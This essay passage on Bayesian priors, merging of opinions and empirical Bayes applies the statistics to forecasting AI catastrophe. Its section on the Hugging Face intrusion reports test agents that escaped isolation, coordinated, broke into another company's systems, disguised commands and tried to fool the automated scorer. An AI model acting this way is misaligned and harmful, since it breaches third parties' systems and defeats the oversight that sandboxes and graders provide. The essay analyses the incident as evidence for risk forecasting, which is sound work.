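Exchangeability is also a stronger claim than it sounds. Ritov warns that when a model has very many unknown quantities, treating them as exchangeable commits the analyst to being nearly certain that the average of any large group of them is close to the average of the rest. Suppose someone assigns independent uniform priors to the failure rates of 1,000 safeguards. She is then about 97% sure that the average rate of the first 500 is within four percentage points of the average of the last 500. Few people would want to be that sure if different teams had built the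 two halves. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that a reasonable person may give some weight to patterns in which order matters, such as a process whose next result depends on the last one, and that her prior as a whole is then not exchangeable.

Anyone who uses past frequencies as a prior for a new case has to make this kind of judgement. The drug company must decide that its next drug is exchangeable with the earlier ones, even if it comes from a new laboratory or is for a different disease. Von Mises's randomness condition does not remove the need for this judgement, because it applies to infinite sequences and every real record is finite.

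The extinction forecaster's prior is more subjective than the company's. The company has to judge which cases belong together but can then take its numbers from those cases, while the forecaster has to judge the numbers as well. The company can also compare its early drugs with its later ones, and a large change in cure rates would be a reason not to pool them. *Not Even Wrong* opens with John Graunt, a London merchant who reported in 1662, from parish death records, that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. To apply that figure to a child born in 1665, a Londoner had to judge that the coming years would resemble the earlier ones. The Great Plague broke out that year, and the same parish records showed how badly that judgement could fail.

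## How far evidence can outweigh the prior when no catastrophe has occurred

Bayesians often answer the charge of subjectivity by saying that priors "wash out", meaning that people who start far apart end up close together once they have seen enough of the same data. This is true for coin tosses. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* follows two observers of a biased coin. One starts with a Beta(1, 8) prior and gives heads a probability of 11%, while the other starts with Beta(8, 1) and gives it 89%. After 600 tosses, about 64% of them heads, the beta-binomial formula gives updated probabilities of 63.5% and 64.7%.

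If the coin had landed tails 600 times in a row, the two estimates of the probability of heads would have been 0.16% and 1.3%. Both are small, but the second is eight times the first, as it was before the first toss. The record of AI catastrophes resembles this run of tails because it contains no events.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

The classic result on washing out is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It concerns two people, P and Q, who hold probabilities over all possible infinite series of observations and then watch the same series unfold. Their disagreement after n observations is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event A:

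d(n) = largest value, over all A, of |P(A given the first n observations) − Q(A given the first n observations)|

If every event with zero probability for P also has zero probability for Q, then Q should give probability 1 to d(n) shrinking to zero. If the condition also holds the other way round, P should do the same. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain the two-way condition as a requirement that the two people agree on which events are possible. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) contains a proof that opinions essentially cannot merge without this condition.

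Forecasters of AI catastrophe seem to meet the condition that they assign zero probability to the same events. The lowest forecast among the skeptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues was 0.0000001%, which is still above zero. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that two forecasters can meet the condition if one gives an event a probability of 1% and the other 99%, but not if one gives it zero and the other one in a million.

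But the condition covers every event that the two people could describe, including long-run patterns. QuantEcon gives the example of one observer who is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another who is certain of 75%. Both think any finite run of tosses is possible, but each rules out the other's long-run frequency, so neither will ever learn from the tosses. A forecaster who was certain that the annual chance of catastrophe was one in 100,000 would likewise attribute any number of disasters to bad luck. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012) note in *Bayes and empirical Bayes* that the condition also often fails in nonparametric problems, where the analyst does not fix the number of unknown quantities in advance. Nobody has a short list of parameters for the future of AI, so the condition is harder for AI forecasters to meet than it sounds.

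The theorem also requires unlimited shared data, which we don't have for AI catastrophe. Only the outcome is sure to settle whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. If no catastrophe has happened by 2101, the skeptics and the concerned group will both put the probability at zero, but nobody will need the forecast by then. If humanity is extinct, there will be nobody whose opinions could merge. Some of the data that arrive earlier are not shared either, because outside researchers lack access to many models.

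Even when both requirements hold, the theorem describes only what each person should expect given her own beliefs. Nielsen and Stewart quote a similar complaint from the philosopher Clark Glymour, that theorems on convergence to the truth show only that rational Bayesians are certain they will end up believing the true hypothesis, not that they will. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, gives a version that does not depend on anyone's own certainty. Either the two forecasters' opinions converge or the data discredit at least one of them, meaning roughly that someone betting at that forecaster's prices could grow rich without limit. A single event that would end all betting cannot discredit a forecaster in this sense.

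A finite amount of evidence does not guarantee agreement. Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts and an election in which each of two parties has two candidates. One expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning and the other gives it 7/12. They then learn who won each primary. The first expert thinks the first party's nominee is the weakest of the four candidates, while the second thinks that nominee is the strongest. Their probabilities move further apart, to 1/3 and 2/3, and neither has made a mistake. Evidence moves two people apart in this way whenever its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower probability and above 1 for the person with the higher probability.

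### Two forecasters and one event

Suppose instead that two forecasters agree that a new finding is ten times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not. One starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe and the other with 25%, the opening medians of the skeptics and the concerned group. The finding raises the first forecaster's odds from 1/999 to 10/999, a probability of about 1%, and the second's from 1/3 to 10/3, or about 77%. The second forecaster's odds are still 333 times the first's, because Bayes's theorem multiplied both by ten.

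| Shared likelihood ratio | Forecaster who started at 0.1% | Forecaster who started at 25% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| 55 | 5.2% | 94.8% | 89.6 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.9997% | 0.1 |

The ratio of 333 between the two odds holds in every row. Moderately alarming evidence widens the gap between the two probabilities in percentage points, which is largest when the shared likelihood ratio is about 55. Only near-conclusive evidence closes the gap again. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 requires evidence that would have had at most a 0.1% probability in a world not headed for catastrophe. In the invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a "no" on the crux question had a likelihood ratio of about 1.27, and reaching 1,000 would take 29 independent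 findings of that strength.

Reassuring evidence narrows the gap between the forecasters in percentage points, as the first row shows. Whether they then agree depends on what they use the estimates for. Someone deciding whether to leave the house might treat 0.01% and 3.2% as much the same, but a government weighing the deaths of billions of people would not.

The forecasters can remove the factor of 333 only by interpreting the evidence differently. If the skeptic considered a finding 333 times more probable given catastrophe and the other forecaster considered it equally probable either way, both would end at 25%. A debate that moves people towards full agreement about likelihoods can therefore leave their priors unchanged, which may partly explain why eight weeks of discussion moved the two medians so little.

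### A record with no events

Rates offer more hope, since a tester can run many trials. With no failures in n trials, the posterior mean from a Beta(a, b) prior is a/(a+b+n). Three priors give these results:

| Prior | Prior mean | After 10 safe trials | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.09% |

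The effect of b on the estimate shrinks quickly as safe trials accumulate. The means of Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 99) start fifty-fold apart, differ by a factor of about two after 100 safe trials, and nearly coincide after 1,000. But the effect of a persists as long as no failure occurs, because for large n the posterior mean is roughly a/n. The estimate from Beta(1, 1) therefore stays about twice the estimate from Beta(0.5, 0.5) however long the safe record grows. An insurer who set premiums in proportion to the estimated failure rate would charge about twice as much under the first prior.

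A factor of two is mild because both priors are conventional. Beta(0.01, 0.99) has the same 1% mean as Beta(1, 99), but it puts almost all its weight on rates very close to zero and a little on rates very close to one. It suits a forecaster who thinks a design is almost certainly safe but might be fatally flawed. After 100 safe trials, its posterior mean is about 0.01%, compared with 0.5% for Beta(1, 99), so two people who both reported "a prior of 1%" would differ by a factor of about 50.

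The first failure would bring such forecasters closer to agreement than any number of successes. If the 101st trial fails, Beta(1, 1) gives 1.9% and Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 1.5%, because the failure adds 1 to a in both priors. QuantEcon's simulations show a related problem with rare events. The lecture generates 80 series of 2,000 observations, with rates drawn from the Beta(1, 8) prior, and measures d(n) between its two observers. In the five series where the observers merge most slowly, the true rate is below 0.4%. The observer with the Beta(8, 1) prior gives almost no weight to rates near zero, so it needs a great many observations to move there.

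### What counts as a trial

A trial of a safeguard is an attempted attack, but a trial for catastrophe could be a year, a model release, a deployment or some other unit. The analyst's choice of unit determines how much weight the prior has. Suppose, for illustration, that in four years without an AI catastrophe, developers released 100 models and customers set up 10,000 deployments, and that this pace continues. If the probability of catastrophe per trial has a Beta(1, b) prior and n trials have passed without one, the probability of at least one catastrophe in the next m trials is m/(b+n+m).

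| Trial | Safe trials so far | Trials in the next year | Risk next year from Beta(1, 1) | Risk next year from Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 4 | 1 | 16.7% | 1.0% |
| Model release | 100 | 25 | 19.8% | 11.2% |
| Deployment | 10,000 | 2,500 | 20.0% | 19.8% |

The uniform prior gives nearly the same answer in all three rows because the past four years contain four times as many trials as next year will, whatever the unit. With Beta(1, 99), the answer ranges from 1% to 20% depending on the unit. This prior has the weight of 100 imaginary trials, which is a century if trials are years but about two weeks if they are deployments. An analyst who reuses a prior with a different unit therefore changes her assumption about the risk without noticing.

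Most people would consider a 17% to 20% risk of catastrophe next year much too high. They may well be right, but four years without a catastrophe cannot be their main reason. Someone who estimates 0.1% is basing that estimate mostly on the prior, or on knowledge of how AI systems work that this simple model leaves out.

All three rows also assume exchangeable trials, but a safe year with weak systems is little evidence about stronger ones. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that systems above some level of capability would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while weaker systems cannot cause one. If every system so far is below that level, a safe year has a probability of 100% whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate does not change. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that systems crossed the level before the year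 began, a safe year has a probability of 98% under the hypothesis, and a credence of 25% in the hypothesis falls only to 24.6%.

Even plentiful data on smaller harms do not settle the probability of a catastrophe. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, uses terrorism as a nearly ideal case because a dataset of more than 13,000 attacks shows a clear statistical pattern in death tolls. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a probability of 3 in a billion that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward curve in the trend could make the result a thousand times smaller, and the slope also varied a great deal over the period studied. AI has caused far fewer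 deaths, so a trend would be harder to establish, and it would describe today's systems rather than the ones people worry about.

### Discounting old evidence

An analyst who thinks old data are partly relevant can use a power prior. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 (ignore them) and 1 (treat them like new data):

prior for the new case ∝ original prior × (likelihood of the old data)^w

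If 100 old trials produced no failures, the likelihood of a failure rate θ is (1−θ)^100. Weighting those trials by 0.1 means raising this likelihood to the power 0.1, which gives (1−θ)^10, the same as for 10 trials with no failures. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the estimated failure rate is then 8.3%. It would be 1.0% at full weight and 33% at a weight of 0.01.

The weights can also vary by generation. If 60 of the 100 trials involved an old model, 30 a later one and 10 the current one, weights of 0.05, 0.2 and 1 would make them count as 3 + 6 + 10 = 19 trials, for an estimate of 4.8%. This is more honest than pooling all the trials or discarding the old ones, because the analyst has to state how relevant she thinks each generation is. It doesn't make the estimate less subjective. If both old and new models had failed fairly often, comparing their failure rates would help set the weights. With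 no failures in either group, there is almost nothing to compare, so the estimate also depends on the analyst's judgement about the weights.

Another argument for distrusting a safe record, known as the "anthropic shadow", is that nobody can observe their own extinction. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, whatever the risk was, so on this argument survival is no evidence that the risk was low. The usual objection is that survival is still more probable if the risk was low. The chance of surviving a century is about 90% at an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, but only 0.6% at an annual risk of 5%. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a volley from fifty marksmen has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though she could not have observed her own death. The objection seems strong for AI, because today's forecasters were alive before frontier AI existed and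 could have assigned probabilities to surviving its first years. The anthropic shadow also has little bearing on disasters that would leave most people alive, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The weakness of early systems is a much better reason to discount the safe record.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as evidence

Forecasters can also learn from events short of catastrophe, if they can agree on how probable those events were. One large event of this kind occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters.

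METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim was to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and confirms that the company ran the test with reduced safeguards and that the agents obtained limited private data.

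How strongly the Hugging Face incident should move a forecaster depends on how probable it was in a world not headed for catastrophe. There is a good case that it was quite probable. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists several mitigating factors: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of its usual guardrails, and it may have set up the test environment badly. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. An optimist can argue that persistent agents given impossible tasks in a poorly isolated environment were bound to do something like this, and that better engineering will fix it.

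This evidence is harder for other optimists to explain. Alexander describes an objection, common in recent years, that language models merely imitate people and have no goals to pursue in unintended ways. On that view, it was very unlikely that hundreds of agents would cooperate for days to cheat a test, as they did. METR also found that agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to produce information for the group, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained commands disguised as other commands. Careless isolation explains how the agents got out better than it explains this behaviour.

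Nobody has measured these likelihoods. The figures below are invented, to show how much they matter.

| View of a world without catastrophe | Probability of the incident in that world | Probability if catastrophe is coming | Likelihood ratio | 0.1% becomes | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless testing makes such incidents common | 80% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.11% | 27% |
| Such incidents are possible but unusual | 30% | 60% | 2 | 0.2% | 40% |
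| Language models do not pursue goals | 5% | 90% | 18 | 1.8% | 86% |

A forecaster who uses the middle row should also have lowered their estimate if no such incident had happened. The likelihood ratio would have been 0.4/0.7, which reduces a credence of 25% to 16%. People who raise their estimates after every incident but never lower them after an uneventful stretch are not following Bayes's theorem.

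The size of an update also depends on how surprised the forecaster was. A posterior cannot exceed the prior divided by the probability that the forecaster gave the evidence beforehand. Alexander writes that "None of this is conceptually new or surprising". If someone who shares his view had given such an incident a 95% probability and started with a prior of 25%, her posterior could be at most 26.3%. The people who predicted the incident should therefore update least. They can reasonably claim that it supports their view over the view of those who called it impossible, but that is a reason for others to update.

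Public reactions rarely include the numbers needed to check how far evidence should outweigh the prior. thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* quotes OpenAI's Micah Carroll as saying that he does not know what will convince people about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) if this does not. He is claiming that others should update, but he gives no probability. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports analysts as saying that the agents' coordination significantly increases the risk of AI escaping human control. If the agents already had these tendencies, the attack should have raised the analysts' estimate of the risk more than the risk itself.

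The incident could even lower an estimate. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that it might shock politicians into acting. A forecaster who expects catastrophe mainly in worlds that get no clear warning could assign the incident a likelihood ratio below 1. Someone who was already more worried, and who thinks governments will ignore the incident, could assign a ratio above 1. Their estimates would then move further apart, as the polling experts' did.

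The same post gives the most explicit report of a changed mind. Its writer used to put p(doom) between 5% and 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", and no longer holds that view, but gives no new figure, so readers cannot calculate the implied likelihood ratio. The writer also describes the change as removing a prior that had acted as an emotional buffer. Replacing a prior is different from updating it. Replacement may be right when an event shows that the old prior was never well considered, but Bayes's theorem gives no rule for choosing the new one. If the new prior already reflects the incident, updating it on the incident would count the same evidence twice.

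## Empirical Bayes: estimating a prior from comparable cases

An analyst who has results from many comparable cases can estimate the prior from them instead of setting it by judgement. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. It has four steps:

1. Collect the results of many cases of one kind, such as the failures of earlier systems in a standard test.
2. Assume that every case has its own true rate, and that all these rates come from one shared distribution.
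3. Estimate that distribution from all the results together.
4. Use the estimate as the prior for the case at hand, and update it on that case's own results.

Suppose the true failure rates of past systems, as estimated in step 3, have a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2%. A Beta(a, b) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s has a + b = m(1−m)/s² − 1, which here is 0.0196/0.0004 − 1 = 48. Since the mean is a/(a + b), a is 0.02 × 48 = 0.96, and the prior is about Beta(0.96, 47), with the weight of 48 imaginary trials.

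A new system fails twice in 50 trials, a raw rate of 4%. The posterior mean is (0.96 + 2)/(48 + 50), or 3.0%. With no failures, it would have been 0.96/98, or 1.0%. In both cases the estimate is about halfway between the raw rate and the 2% average, an effect called shrinkage. A uniform prior would have given 5.8% and 1.9%.

Across this population, shrinkage roughly halves the mean squared error after 50 trials, from 0.000384 for the raw rate to 0.000196. But it makes the estimates for unusual systems worse. If a system's true failure rate is 10%, its raw rate will be right on average, but its shrunken estimate will average only 6.1%. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (Nguyen, Pal and Dang, 2026) cites an older proof that no way of shrinking several such rates beats the raw rates for every possible set of true values. An analyst who is mainly worried about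 the rare dangerous system should therefore report the raw result as well.

### Luck and real differences

Step 3 is harder than it looks because nobody observes the true rates. Raw rates vary between systems partly because the true rates differ and partly by chance. If every past system had 50 trials, the variance of the raw rates is the variance of the true rates plus the average of θ(1−θ)/50. In the example, the variance of the raw rates is 0.000400 + 0.000384 = 0.000784, which gives a standard deviation of 2.8%.

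An analyst who mistook this 2.8% for the spread of the true rates would use a prior with the weight of only 24 imaginary trials, which would give chance variation in the new system's results too much influence. The two estimates for the new system would then be 3.4% and 0.6% instead of 3.0% and 1.0%.

Even if every system had a true failure rate of exactly 2%, raw rates from 50 trials would have a standard deviation of 1.98% by chance. An observed spread of 2% would therefore be no evidence that the systems differ, and the best estimate for the new system would be close to 2% whether it failed twice or never.

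The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes* has a medical example of the same problem. In 844 cancer operations, surgeons removed between 1 and 69 lymph nodes per patient and recorded how many were malignant. In 340 patients, or 40%, none were. The chapter fits a prior to all the operations, and in that prior only 12% of patients have a true probability of 1% or less that a node is malignant. The percentages differ because a patient with no malignant nodes out of two, for example, could easily have a true probability of 20%. For a patient with three malignant nodes out of six, using the prior lowers the estimate from 50% to 44.6%.

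### Robbins's formula

Herbert Robbins introduced the name "empirical Bayes" in his 1956 paper *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*. He wanted to obtain the estimate that someone who knew the true prior would make. He complained that arbitrary rules for choosing a prior, such as Jeffreys's, did not solve the problem of not knowing it.

His best-known result is for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events in a fixed period when events occur independently at a constant rate. At a rate θ, the probability of x events is e^(−θ) × θ^x / x!. Let f(x) be the proportion of all cases that have x events. Then

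E[rate | x] = (x + 1) × f(x + 1) / f(x)

The prior does not appear in this formula, so an analyst can apply it just by counting cases. The formula follows from the usual posterior mean, which is the average over the prior of θ × P(x given θ), divided by the average over the prior of P(x given θ). The denominator is f(x) by definition. In the numerator, θ times the Poisson probability of x events equals (x + 1) times the Poisson probability of x + 1 events, so the average is (x + 1) × f(x + 1).

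The method has an established use in car insurance, where claims are fairly rare. According to *Empirical Bayes*, actuaries already had similar formulas before Robbins published his. The chapter gives one year of claims data for the 9,461 customers of a European insurer, who averaged 0.21 claims each.

| Claims this year | Customers | Expected claims next year, Robbins's formula | Expected claims next year, fitted gamma prior |
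|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 42 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.57 |

The first estimate is 1,317/7,840. A customer who has a year without claims is a better risk than average, but still far from zero risk, and the insurer can estimate how much better without relying on anyone's opinion about how drivers vary.

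The formula is unreliable where few customers share a count. It predicts six claims for someone who made five and fewer than two for someone who made six. One customer made seven claims, and the formula predicts none for that person because nobody made eight. *Empirical Bayes estimation* (2022) proves that Robbins's formula can fail to approach the best possible estimate, however many cases there are, unless the analyst stops applying it above some count.

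### Fitting a prior by marginal likelihood

The last column of the table comes from a parametric version of the method, in which the analyst assumes a shape for the prior and estimates only its parameters. For Poisson rates the usual shape is the gamma distribution. For failure rates it is the beta distribution, under which x failures in n trials have the probability

C(n, x) × B(a + x, b + n − x) / B(a, b)

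Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n trials fail, and B is the beta function, which statistical software can compute. This probability is called the marginal likelihood because it averages over the unknown true rate. The analyst multiplies the marginal likelihoods of all past cases and searches for the a and b that make the product largest. The formula already allows for chance variation within each case, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for it separately.

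In the insurance data, each additional claim raises the fitted estimate by about 0.234. The fitted prior therefore counts as much as about 3.3 imaginary years of driving, and a customer's own year gets 23% of the weight in the estimate. Assuming a gamma prior smooths out the erratic values at the bottom of the table, but the data don't guarantee that drivers' true claim rates follow a gamma distribution.

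A third approach estimates the whole prior without assuming its shape. The analyst looks for the prior whose predicted counts are closest to the observed ones, an idea Robbins sketched at the end of his paper and credited to Jacob Wolfowitz. In a simulation with a uniform prior, *Optimal empirical Bayes estimation for the Poisson model via minimum-distance methods* (2022) found that this approach came close to the ideal estimate much more consistently than Robbins's formula did. *Function estimation in the empirical Bayes setting* (2026) extends both approaches from the rate itself to other quantities, such as its powers.

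### Which cases belong together

When the new case belongs to the population the prior describes, the posterior is a frequency among cases like it, as it was for the drug company whose prior matched its drugs. The insurer's 0.168 is an average over customers who made no claims in a year, and the insurer can check it against those customers' claims the next year.

Someone still has to decide which cases belong to the population, as the company did for its next drug. Robbins assumed that each new problem's rate is drawn from the same unknown distribution.

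The choice of which past systems to compare with can matter as much as the choice of prior. Suppose half of the past systems with the 2% average were of one design, with a mean failure rate of 1%, and half were of another, with a mean of 3%. If the true rates vary equally within each design, the standard deviation within each is about 1.7%. A new system with no failures in 50 trials then has an estimated failure rate of 0.4% if it is of the first design and 2.0% if it is of the second, compared with 1.0% when the analyst pools the two designs. Each estimate is based on a real population, but none of them may apply if the new system is of a third design.

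Sometimes the data can show how relevant the other cases are. Rognon-Vael and Rossell study gene expression in human colon cancer, using a list of genes that mattered in mice. They use the patients' data to estimate how strongly being on the list is linked to mattering in people, rather than have a biologist declare that a listed gene has, say, a 90% probability of mattering. They think that experts seldom have such precise knowledge, and that a badly wrong probability could make the results worse than ignoring the list. In their examples, the results are usually close to those of a fully Bayesian analysis, though the differences are not negligible for colon cancer.

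That approach needs informative results from the new population. A record without catastrophes provides almost none, just as a record without failures did not help to weight old trials.

### Using the data twice

A common objection to empirical Bayes is that it uses the same data twice. *Posterior concentration rates for empirical Bayes procedures* (Donnet, Rivoirard and colleagues, 2014) states the principle behind this objection, which is that an analyst should in theory choose a prior independently of the data. If the new system's two failures help to fit the prior, they raise the estimate once through the prior and again through the update.

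The simplest reply is to leave the new case out and fit the prior to the others. With thousands of cases, this hardly changes the estimate. Removing one customer who made no claims that year from the insurance data changes the estimate from 1,317/7,840 to 1,317/7,839, which is still 0.168.

Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2026), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, offer a different defence. They treat the fitted prior as a computational shortcut to the posterior a genuine Bayesian would reach, and examine when the shortcut is accurate. This is a good answer for someone who already accepts Bayesian methods, but the accuracy has to be proved for each kind of model. Neither defence deals with the related problem that the analyst then treats the estimated prior as exactly right, which makes the posterior look more certain than it should when there are few past cases.

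An analyst with a fixed prior reaches the same posterior whether two batches of data arrive together or one after the other, as Rognon-Vael and Rossell explain. Empirical Bayes can also break this rule. If the analyst fits a new prior when the second batch arrives, she may reach a different posterior, because her first posterior used a prior she has since replaced. She can avoid the problem by fitting the prior before she tests the new system and keeping it, but then she can't use later cases to learn more about the population.

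### Too few cases, and hierarchical models

A more serious problem arises when there are few past cases. Nguyen and colleagues consider the extreme case, a single count of x failures in n trials, and show that no finite a and b maximise the marginal likelihood. When there is at least one failure and at least one success, the fit keeps improving as the prior concentrates around the observed rate x/n. The posterior then repeats the raw rate, so the analyst gains nothing from using the prior.

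Robbins never proposed the method for a single case, but the same problem can arise with several. Suppose five past systems each failed exactly once in 50 trials. The best-fitting prior is again a spike, this time at 2%, because the five results vary less than chance alone would usually make them. If a sixth system then fails five times in 50, its estimated failure rate stays at 2%, although a system with that rate would fail five or more times in 50 trials only about 0.3% of the time.

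A hierarchical model avoids this overconfidence. The analyst gives a and b a prior of their own, called a hyperprior, and averages over it instead of estimating them. In a simple version, she gives equal probability to the hypotheses that all systems share a 2% failure rate and that their rates follow Beta(0.96, 47). The five past results are about seven times more probable if the rate is shared, which leaves the second hypothesis with a probability of 12%. The sixth system's five failures are about six times more probable if the rates vary, which raises that probability to 44%. Averaging the two hypotheses' estimates for the sixth system, 2% and 6.1%, by their probabilities gives about 3.8%.

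This estimate depends on the hyperprior. If the analyst had started with only a 10% probability that the rates vary, the estimate would have been 2.3%. With hundreds of past systems, the analyst could usually tell whether the rates vary, and the starting probability would hardly matter, but five are too few for this. A hierarchical model thus moves the subjective prior up one level, where the analyst can correct it if there are enough cases.

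A hyperprior still requires judgement. Rizzelli and colleagues point out that it usually has its own parameters, which somebody has to choose. Rognon-Vael and Rossell add that averaging a family of priors over a hyperprior produces a single prior, which the analyst has fixed before seeing the data.

### When the two methods agree

Petrone and colleagues prove that, given enough data, empirical Bayes and hierarchical models agree under some conditions but cannot agree under others. Their theorem concerns a fixed set of one or more unknown parameters, about which more and more data arrive. The analyst picks the prior with the highest marginal likelihood from a family of priors.

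Whether the empirical Bayes and hierarchical posteriors converge depends on how much density the priors in the family can put on the true value. If this density has an upper limit, the model meets certain regularity conditions, and the hyperprior leaves a smooth, positive density around the true value, then the largest difference between the two posteriors' probabilities for any event shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The fitted prior also settles on the member of the family that puts the most density on the true value.

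The posteriors may not converge if some priors in the family can concentrate on the true value without limit. The normal distribution provides examples of both convergence and non-convergence.

- If the analyst fixes the spread of a normal prior and estimates only its centre, the density has an upper limit and the method behaves well.
- If she fixes the centre and estimates the spread, trouble arises when her guess of the centre is exactly right. The estimated spread can then be zero, and the probability of this does not vanish as data accumulate. The posterior becomes completely certain of her guess.
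- If she estimates both, the spread is always zero, and the posterior is completely certain of the sample average however few data she has.

Petrone and colleagues therefore advise against fitting the spread of a prior this way unless the analyst wants very strong shrinkage. They connect the problem to earlier work by Scott and Berger on choosing which variables belong in a model. In that setting, the estimated probability that a variable belongs can be exactly 0 or 1, which no later evidence could change.

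These results concern a single unknown constant, so they do not show that the two methods agree for a population of past systems. The 2012 paper leaves populations aside, and Rizzelli and colleagues give the single-constant problem a separate name, "empirical Bayes in Bayes". A constant has no population of true rates behind it, so there is no true prior to estimate. The probability of an AI catastrophe looks more like such a constant than like the rate for one insurance customer among thousands. The theorem offers little help there either, because it requires plentiful data about the unknown quantity itself.

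### When every past case has zero events

Empirical Bayes fails when no past case has had an event. Robbins's formula estimates the event rate for a case with no events by dividing the number of cases with exactly one event by the number with none. If no case has had an event, the estimate is zero.

The parametric version gives the same answer. Under a beta prior, the probability of no failures in n trials is

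b/(a+b) × (b+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (b+n−1)/(a+b+n−1)

Every factor is below 1 and approaches 1 as a shrinks towards zero or b grows without limit. Nguyen and colleagues use this to show that, for a single count of zero, the marginal likelihood rises towards 1 without reaching a maximum. They find the same for Poisson counts with a gamma prior. The argument extends to many cases, because the probability of an all-zero record is a product of such expressions. The best fit therefore lies at the edge of the allowed range, where the prior mean is zero, and a new case without failures gets an estimated risk of exactly zero.

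That estimate of catastrophe risk would be zero whether there had been three safe cases or three million, so it is useless for judging how much safety a clean record has demonstrated.

An analyst can forbid such extreme priors, but the estimate will depend on the limit she sets. Suppose she keeps the prior's weight at 48 imaginary trials and requires its mean to be at least 0.1%. With no failures anywhere, the best fit is the lowest mean she allows, and a new system that passes 50 trials gets an estimate of about 0.05%. Requiring a mean of at least 1% would raise the estimate to about 0.5%. A hierarchical model also gives an estimate above zero, but that estimate depends heavily on the hyperprior, much as the estimates from a safe record depended on the parameter a.

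A single event is enough to make the estimate nonzero, but not to make it reliable. If one of 10,000 past cases had one event and the rest had none, Robbins's formula would give a rate of 1/9,999, or about 0.01%, for cases without events. A second case with one event would double that rate.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Empirical Bayes has nevertheless had some success with things that nobody has yet observed. In the 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and he wanted to know how many new species another year would bring. The statistician R. A. Fisher found a way to answer him. In the version that *Empirical Bayes* presents, the expected number of new species is

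y₁t − y₂t² + y₃t³ − …

where y₁ is the number of species caught once, y₂ the number caught twice and so on, and t is the length of the new period divided by that of the old one. One more year makes t one half, and the formula gives about 45 new species, with a standard error of about 11. It becomes unstable when the new period is longer than the old one. Fisher's own answer used a gamma prior and could reach further ahead, but the chapter describes such long projections as educated guessing.

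The chapter does not report whether Corbet found the 45 new species the formula predicted, but Shakespeare's vocabulary provided a rough test. In 1985 a scholar found a 429-word poem that some experts attribute to Shakespeare. Based on how many words appear once, twice and so on in his known works, the formula predicted that the poem would contain about seven words not found in those works, and it contained nine.

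This formula can't estimate the risk of a catastrophe when nothing like it has ever happened. It works for Corbet's data because he had caught many species only once or twice, and rare species resemble unseen ones. If he had caught nothing, every term would have been zero. A database of AI incidents could support an estimate of how often the next entry will be of a new type. It would not show whether that entry will be a chatbot's embarrassing reply or an incident that kills a million people, since a new type is not necessarily a more severe one.

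### Opinions are not cases

A forecaster with no past catastrophes to draw on might use expert opinions instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's 22 skeptics and concerned participants each gave an opening probability of existential catastrophe. An analyst could fit a beta distribution to these probabilities, using much the same arithmetic as the insurer, and call the result an empirical prior.

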